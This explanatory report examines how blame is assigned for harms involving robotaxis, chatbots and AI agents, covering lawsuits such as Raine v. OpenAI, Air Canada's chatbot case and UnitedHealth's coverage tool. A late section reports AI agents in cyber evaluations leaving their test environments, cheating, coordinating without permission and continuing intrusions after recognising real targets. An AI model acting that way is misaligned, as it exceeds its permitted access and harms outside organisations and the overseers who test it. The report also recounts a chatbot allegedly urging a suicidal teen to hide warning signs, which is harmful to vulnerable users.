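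In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise told reporters about the other driver but left out the dragging. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Waymo has been more open, though it too chooses where its account of a crash begins. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before impact. By Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison begins when the child came into view. NHTSA asked about the moments before, and whether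 the car should already have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time.

Sometimes a company has no one else to blame. After a school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and conceded that its cars should have behaved better. Tesla, which began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, gave outsiders less information for judging its crashes. In the crash reports it had to file with NHTSA that year, it withheld the descriptions of what happened as confidential business information.

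### Crashes per mile

Companies have a serious defence that automation could reduce road deaths overall, whatever happened in any single crash. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of road deaths to human error and said that automation could reduce them significantly. After Brown's death, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a journalist to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. Tesla had counted one death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in 94 million for all American vehicles and one in 60 million worldwide. Going from the worldwide rate to the Autopilot rate would cut deaths by 54%, which is probably how Musk got his half million.

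One death is too few to support this. If deaths occur at random, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 5 billion miles to one in 23 million, and the higher rate would be four times the American average. Drivers also used Autopilot in new cars and mostly on highways, where there are fewer deaths per mile.

Waymo's figures are much better. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so others can check the count. These results are a good reason to allow robotaxis, though they do not show who was at fault in a particular crash. Waymo's cars were also passing stopped school buses in 2025.

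### What independent investigators change

In both Tempe and Florida, the police named one or two people and the NTSB later added a company's decisions. Its investigations added causes more than they moved blame from one party to another, and in Tempe they did not change who went to court. They had more effect on what companies and officials changed. Uber put a second employee back in the car, left the Volvo's automatic braking switched on and began monitoring its drivers in real time, though it began these changes before the final report. Pennsylvania officials said the crash had significantly influenced their new testing guidance.

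The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the Tempe inquiry, and Tesla supplied the data on Brown's car. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Federal law bars using its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so jurors hear mostly from experts paid by the two sides.

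## How do AI companies and bereaved families explain deaths linked to chatbots?

No public investigator steps in when someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. The family may find the transcripts on a phone, and the company has its own copy and anything its monitoring software recorded. Each side's lawyers decide which messages to quote.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and offered to draft his note. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice a warning sign and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden.

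The complaint traces these replies to decisions at OpenAI. The model Adam used, GPT-4o, stored personal details from past conversations by default and tended to flatter its users. Altman allegedly moved its launch to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Five days before the launch, OpenAI changed its written rules for the model. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss self-harm, but the new rules required it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and stay in the conversation, without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead.

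In November 2025, OpenAI responded that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, the harm came "in whole or in part" from Adam's own misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product. TechSpot reports that OpenAI cited its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide and tell them not to treat the output as their only source of truth.

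The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had programmed it to act (Carrier Management, 2025). Both sides were writing for a court. Defence lawyers list every argument they might need because they can lose the right to make an argument they leave out, so the list is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes. Edelson's firm gains from a large award, and the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, describes in its *Litigation Case Study* how it helped shape the publicity for the lawsuit.

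Both sides also rely on counts that prove little. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a reply urging him to call a crisis line would probably count as a mention. OpenAI's 100 referrals are also hard to interpret, because if Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, as the complaint alleges, he had over 3,000 in the last 11 days of his life alone. How ChatGPT replied when he was in most danger matters more, because a single reply telling him to hide a warning sign could undo the effect of many referrals.

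Some of the complaint's evidence about design is weaker than it looks. Adam's use rose steeply after the rule change of February 2025, but he might have written more anyway if he was becoming more ill. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after Adam died. An instruction to let people feel heard may not have been intended to keep them online, since crisis counsellors also try to make people feel heard.

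The evidence about long conversations is stronger, and it comes from OpenAI. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time in tests with a single question, but 73.5% of the time in a later test with several rounds of conversation. The later test was meant to be harder, so length may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and Adam's conversations were very long.

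No jury has decided what caused his death. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Seven other plaintiffs had asked for the grouping. OpenAI supported it, and a delay usually suits a defendant, while the Raines opposed it. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and eight state attorneys general had also sued (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

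### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had drawn him into a sexualised and dependent relationship with one of the characters.

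The company argued that the First Amendment protected the character's messages as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims go ahead. This defence does not dispute the cause of the death and could succeed even if the chatbot's words had plainly contributed, so Conway's ruling did not address whether they had. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

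### When is a rule in the terms of use a safeguard?

American product law generally holds manufacturers liable for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. This is a problem for the claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable. OpenAI evidently foresaw that some users would discuss suicide, because it forbade them to do so and had written instructions for how the model should respond when they did.

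A rule protects people if it changes what happens when someone is about to break it. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but ChatGPT did not check that they had it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. The complaint also points out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI could make software enforce a rule when it chose to. That comparison is a little unfair, because a refusal barely affects a music fan, while ending the conversation might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But ChatGPT could have refused only to give information about suicide methods and kept talking.

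OpenAI has a stronger argument when it cites its rule against getting round safeguards, since someone who deceives a product usually bears more of the blame for the result. But the New York Times reported that Adam used a pretext he had found in one of ChatGPT's own replies. In the language of Malle and colleagues' Path Model, the terms of use gave Adam a formal obligation, but a suicidal 16-year-old may have had little capacity to meet it.

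### Does an earlier illness weaken the case?

OpenAI's best argument about causation is that Adam might have died without ChatGPT. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years is at much higher risk than most teenagers. It seems to follow that the chatbot probably made less difference to him, but the arithmetic does not support this. Let R₀ be a person's risk of suicide without the chatbot and R₁ the risk with it. If the chatbot never prevents a death, the chance that it made the difference for someone who died is

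(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

If a chatbot doubles the risk, this is one half, whether the baseline risk R₀ was one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. Illness weakens the case only if the chatbot raises an ill person's risk by a smaller proportion than a healthy person's, which is possible, but nobody has measured it. A bad design can also cause more deaths among ill people because their baseline risk is higher. Doubling a risk of one in 100,000 adds one death per 100,000 people, while doubling a risk of one in 1,000 adds 100.

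The law is similarly divided. A careless defendant is normally liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. But courts traditionally treated suicide as a free and deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, as Hart and Honoré's theory would. An ill person's decision is less free, so evidence of illness, though it helps OpenAI in other ways, makes it harder for the company to argue that the suicide broke the chain.

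### How many tragic transcripts would coincidence produce?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the grouped cases said ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. About 49,000 of some 335 million Americans die by suicide each year, or 14.6 per 100,000. The table combines these figures, assuming that American users show these signs at the same rate as other users and that ChatGPT does not affect anyone's risk of suicide.

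| Group | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users worldwide who show signs of suicidal planning | 700 million × 0.15% | 1.05 million a week |
| American users who show such signs | 67.7 million × 0.15% | About 102,000 a week |
| American users who die by suicide | 67.7 million × 14.6 / 100,000 | About 9,900 a year, or 190 a week |

The last figure is rough, because ChatGPT's users are younger than the population as a whole. But if only one in ten of those who died had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, there would still be nearly 1,000 such transcripts a year in the United States, even if no reply had ever made a difference. Altman's cruder estimate, in September 2025, was that 1,500 people a week worldwide might talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide. The number of lawsuits (33 in the San Francisco group, some from people who survived) is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT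 makes suicide more common.

It is not evidence of safety either. If ChatGPT raised every user's risk by 2%, about 200 more Americans would die each year. Neither that increase nor a decrease of the same size would be noticeable in national statistics, since the annual total rose by about 2,200 in 2021 alone. By the formula above, 98% of the deaths among users would have happened anyway, but the average cannot show whether a particular death was one of them. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is not excused by the fact that hospital patients die every day of the illnesses that brought them in.

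A court has to read the chatbot's replies to judge a particular death. Coincidence would explain many transcripts in which a user talks about suicide, but not replies that discourage the user from telling anyone. Transcripts sometimes also show signs that the chatbot influenced the user. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told reporters for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind" suffers among people. This suggests that the conversations affected how he thought, although it is much harder to tell whether they affected what he did.

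### Do chatbots worsen or relieve distress?

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among those with access to Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. But the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff watched the conversations and could step in, supervision that ChatGPT's users don't have.

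In a second trial that year, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more. In a 2026 survey of nearly 21,000 American adults, Roy Perlis and colleagues found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but they also could not tell whether AI use was the cause.

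Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested chatbots' replies in 2025 by putting 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each. The chatbots handled the most dangerous questions fairly cautiously but were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Fortune (2025) notes that the researchers did not test conversations with several exchanges, in which OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who worked on the study, told Fortune that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by suggesting a hotline, whereas a clinician can take charge.

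None of these studies can measure the effect of chatbots on suicide. At the ordinary American suicide rate, a four-week trial with 981 people would average 0.011 suicides, or about one in every 90 such trials. Chatbots built for therapy and monitored by staff probably relieve mild or moderate distress. The average effect of general chatbots is unknown and, as with social media, an average could hide serious harm to a few people.

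### Can a company that monitors conversations deny that it foresaw the harm?

The complaint in *Raine* reports that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. OpenAI offers outside developers a tool for scoring messages, so the family's lawyers may have produced some of these figures after his death. If so, those figures show that the company could have known about the risk, but not whether it did. The tool is also fallible, and scored the last image Adam sent at 0% for risk.

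OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the plans of a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It made this argument in September 2026, when it asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow answered that free speech does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. OpenAI's claim about what it knew could well be true, but that depends on what its software and staff had noticed before the shooting, and a court usually rules on a motion to dismiss before the company has to hand over records that would show this.

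On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself, as Chiang (2026) recounts in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it.

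*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's request to dismiss the school shooting lawsuits, most of which became public on December 7. OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to act when a patient threatens a particular person, which the California Supreme Court created in *Tarasoff* in 1976. It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

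Those refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but also of how often the software had detected something wrong. The same is true of the referrals in *Raine*. The more warnings a company cites to show that it took care, the harder it is to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. The ban does not settle the matter either, since Van Rootselaar was evidently using ChatGPT again that autumn. OpenAI says she disliked the newer model for steering her towards help, and that her use then fell by more than 90%.

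OpenAI still has a serious argument against a general duty to report. A therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them, while OpenAI, by the figures above, has about 102,000 American users a week who show signs of suicidal planning. About 190 users die by suicide each week, so reporting everyone who shows these signs would mean at least 530 reports for each death. The ratio would be far worse for mass shootings, which are much rarer. Wrong reports can bring armed police to the homes of people in crisis. Users also object to surveillance. In September 2026 two of them sued OpenAI for letting outside reviewers read private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. But the argument has less force for one account that employees had already picked out, read and argued about than for hundreds of thousands of unexamined accounts.

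British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It is easy to defend the claim that a call "could have" prevented it, but to prove that the missing call was a but-for cause, the province would have to show that the police would have acted on it and that their action would still have mattered eight months later. The province is also an interested party, since blaming OpenAI draws attention away from anything its own schools and health services missed.

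Altman has apologised publicly for not alerting the police, which is compatible with denying liability because a company can regret a decision it was legally free to make. OpenAI's position on the transcripts is more awkward, because it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively while asking the court to keep those quotations sealed, partly for privacy. Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered most of them opened and noted that neither the police nor any provincial body had asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also complained of "selective portions" in *Raine* and filed the full chats under seal. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Privacy is a good reason for caution about a dead teenager's messages, but it is less convincing when the family wants more of them published than the company does.

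### Who gains from blaming scarce care?

Many clinicians and researchers point out that people confide in chatbots because they cannot find or afford a therapist. Jacobson, explaining why Therabot might be useful, has said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Companies that sell therapy apps use the same shortage to attract investors and customers, and insurers and governments could save money if chatbots replaced clinicians. Citing the shortage also helps a company in court, because it adds a but-for cause for which the company is not responsible.

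The shortage of therapists is real, and many people who point it out have nothing to sell. But it gives OpenAI only a limited defense. If people use ChatGPT because they have no therapist, the company should expect conversations like Adam's and design for them. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI pointed to the people around Adam rather than to the health system. It said he had told ChatGPT that he had asked them for help and they had ignored him, which shifts attention to individuals who may be grieving.

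### Safety changes and denials

Both companies changed their products while denying that the products had caused these deaths. About a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI promised further changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that the company never delivered them.

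California is an exception to the usual American rule that later repairs cannot be used to prove fault. Its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that juries may hear about such repairs when the claim is that a product was defective, whether or not its maker was careless. The Raines make such a claim. The repairs cannot show that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but how quickly OpenAI built the alerts suggests that it could have offered them earlier. His parents learned what he had been writing only when they searched his devices after he died. An alert might have reached them in time, but only if they had linked their account to his.

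## When do organisations blame the AI system themselves?

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam and the people around him, and said ChatGPT had not caused his death. In other disputes, organisations blame the software. This can suggest that nobody in the organisation chose the outcome, which helps a company facing a refund claim or a lawsuit. It can also suggest that the technology is powerful, which helps a company that sells AI or wants investors to think it uses AI well.

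### Air Canada and UnitedHealth

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow this, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

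Those words are the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument, though many articles present them as the airline's own. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee who may not have been a lawyer argued the airline's case. The airline mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It apparently offered no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. Its argument would have been just as weak if a human had given the advice, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

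Air Canada also blamed the customer. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the reply had linked to a page with the correct rules. The tribunal held that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, by contrast denies that its software made coverage decisions. Patients and their families sued the company in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors "adhere precisely" to the forecast when deciding whether to keep paying for care. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told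 Becker's that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI" (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

This denial protects UnitedHealth because the remaining claims depend on the company's own promises. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the judge dismissed several claims in February 2025 but kept two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The plaintiffs say the company's contracts promised that physicians would decide. The company broke that promise if the tool decided, but may have kept it if physicians did, even where they were wrong. Air Canada would have escaped liability if its chatbot had been independent, while UnitedHealth benefits if its tool only gave advice. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm on its own, but that rule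 does not stop a company from arguing that the AI made no decision.

UnitedHealth's account may be true, and it can be tested. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every patient, physicians had almost no discretion, and those who signed the refusals would be in Elish's moral crumple zone. If it applied to an average, physicians could often have disagreed with the tool, as long as longer and shorter stays balanced out. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a court order of March 9, 2026 that requires UnitedHealth to hand over many internal documents, some from as early as 2017. These may show whether the goal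 applied to each patient or to an average.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who blame a chatbot for inventing a court case are usually right that it did. Courts seldom dispute this, but hold that it makes no difference. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT said he had not known it could make them up. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the other side could not find them.

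That decision is an early entry in the researcher Damien Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Less than ten months later, on October 10, 2026, it had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI. Some of the growth must come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. The list also includes cases involving people without lawyers, and it counts invented material whether or not anyone blamed the tool.

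Penalties have grown too. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 over false citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*. In Alabama that year, a federal judge removed three lawyers from a case because she thought fines were not deterring anyone. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

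Lawyers have a better excuse when the mistake comes from a specialised research tool, since some vendors have advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have a

1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84%

chance of getting at least one bad answer. The vendor's product is then a but-for cause, and the lawyer may have a fair complaint against the vendor. But a tool that fails so often is also one whose answers a lawyer has to check, and it takes only minutes to find out whether a case exists. In the terms of the Path Model, lawyers have both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. Someone representing themselves, without a subscription to a legal database, has less capacity.

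### Layoffs attributed to AI

An employer that says AI has replaced its staff sounds more impressive to investors than one that admits it hired too many people or is losing sales. The usual source for how often employers blame AI for job cuts is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help the people they lay off. It counts announced job cuts in the United States by the reason the employer gives. The 2026 figures below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. The 2025 AI figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

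| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Employer did not cite AI | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

*AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) covers the three months up to May. By the end of July, employers had cited AI for 112,713 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They cited it for fewer than 9,000 from August to October, then for 20,992 in November, or 28% of that month's total. The count rises and falls with a few large announcements and is unlikely to track when AI actually replaces workers. Some of the announcements concern cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to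 30% by 2030.

Relabelling old kinds of layoffs as AI-related cannot explain most of the fall in other cuts in the table, about half of which came from government, where 2025 was an exceptional year. It is more reasonable to suspect relabelling among technology companies, which made up most of the employers citing AI before November. From January to October, their total cuts were about 30,000 higher than a year earlier, while cuts attributed to AI in all industries were about 73,000 higher. If most of the increase in AI-attributed cuts was in technology, those companies were giving other reasons for fewer cuts than before. Employers can also use the AI explanation loosely, as Amazon did in October 2025 when it announced 14,000 office job cuts with a message about how transformative AI was. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right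 now at least".

There is some evidence that AI really has displaced workers. CFi.CN reports that, according to several studies, AI has not caused mass unemployment, but large companies that adopt it have cut relatively more staff, and people early in their careers have suffered more. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4% that month, although employers shed 6,000 jobs. But the cuts in the table would hardly show up in national figures. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so 142,393 in 11 months is less than 1% of the total.

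The count can also be too low. It leaves out graduates whom nobody hires, and an employer that fears bad publicity can call an AI-related layoff "restructuring". AI can cause a layoff without doing anybody's work, if a company dismisses staff to pay for AI or because it expects the software to improve. An employer that blames AI for such a layoff is telling the truth about the cause, but employees would be wrong to conclude that AI could already do their jobs.

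### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during tests of AI agents' hacking skills, agents had left the test environment and entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents involving its Claude models. Both companies named several causes but stressed different ones.

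| Cause | OpenAI's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Main emphasis: agents cheated, would not give up and worked together without permission | One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real |
| The test set-up | OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers | Main emphasis: the instructions ruled out internet access, but the models had it |
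| Company practice | Staff saw warning signs in late May, and OpenAI responded too weakly | Anthropic and its testing partner had not checked or monitored the tests closely enough |

OpenAI's emphasis changed as more facts came out. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still described "dangerous actions that no human directed", but also admitted the missed warnings. OpenAI had found that its usual safeguards could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These findings make the company's own choices look like but-for causes, and they are more credible because OpenAI had no interest in reaching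 them.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who start from the model's behaviour, as some officials now examining the incident may do, risk making the company's defence for it. They point out that in late June, after a monitoring alert, OpenAI staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the company resumed testing on July 7 after a further alert. This is strong evidence against treating the incident as an unforeseeable escape. But they go too far in calling the agents' outputs "simply the result" of human decisions. Some agents in the same tests refused to join the intrusion, so the set-up alone does not explain why others took part.

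By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. This description is reasonable, since the models had been given false information about where they were, but it also suits a company that sells its models partly on their safety. In all four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. Another model noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that this model's conduct fell short. The company also says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to preventing a repeat but leaves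 open how much its testing partner, Irregular, contributed to the incidents.

### Why the companies went public

Legal duty probably explains little of the decision to disclose. A California official told lawmakers that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, and the research group LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether any state's reporting law applied. A cautious lawyer can still recommend disclosure when the law is unclear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI later asked the state to toughen its law. The request could be sincere, and tougher rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

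Anthropic has a better claim to candour than OpenAI. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so it could perhaps have kept quiet. But it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI had taken the worst of the publicity, and its post lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly in ways that flatter Anthropic. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, reported it to the police and begun to suspect a leading AI company.

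Critics also suspected that OpenAI's announcement was advertising. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down how serious the matter was. OpenAI had used the announcement to invite security teams to apply for access to its models. Klonick, a law professor, writes that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", but does not think OpenAI staged the breach. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the idea of a stunt ridiculous, since OpenAI lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. The company also says it paused its largest planned training run, which would be expensive to do for publicity. OpenAI could still have described a real failure in the way that suited it best.

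Outsiders can check OpenAI's claims about its models better than its claims about its managers. The company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This scope made sense for specialists in model behaviour, but it left out the warnings in May and June and the staff's decision to let the tests continue.

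## What do critics, plaintiffs' lawyers and rival companies gain from blaming the model?

Critics who accuse AI companies of slanting their accounts often have their own interests at stake. A law firm that sues OpenAI may earn a large fee, campaigners need donors, and a rival chatbot maker would like OpenAI's customers. The lawyers' interests are the easiest to examine because law firms advertise their terms.

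### Contingency fees

The Social Media Victims Law Center, an American law firm that represents nearly 2,000 families, charges nothing unless it recovers money for them. Morgan & Morgan, which describes itself as America's largest injury firm, offers the same terms in chatbot cases. Under a contingency fee, the lawyers usually pay the costs of the case and take a share of any award, often about a third. Few bereaved families could otherwise afford to sue a company like OpenAI.

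The fee also affects whom the lawyers sue. Suppose a case costs $1 million to take to trial and has a one in four chance of success. If the fee is a third of the award, the lawyers break even when

1/4 × 1/3 × award = $1 million

which means an award of $12 million. Hardly any individual could pay that. If a chatbot and a reckless friend both contributed to a death, the lawyers would therefore sue the chatbot's maker, even if the friend had done more to cause it. They cannot sue the model itself. The choice of defendant is therefore weak evidence of who was most to blame.

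Contingency fees also discourage hopeless cases, because lawyers lose their own money when a case fails. The deterrent is weaker when courts group thousands of similar claims, because a company may pay to settle them all before anyone has tested each one. Law firms competing for clients also have little reason to dwell on doubts. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, a page that offers free consultations, says the Raine family's count of 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide is "demonstrating systematic failure", although no court has examined the count.

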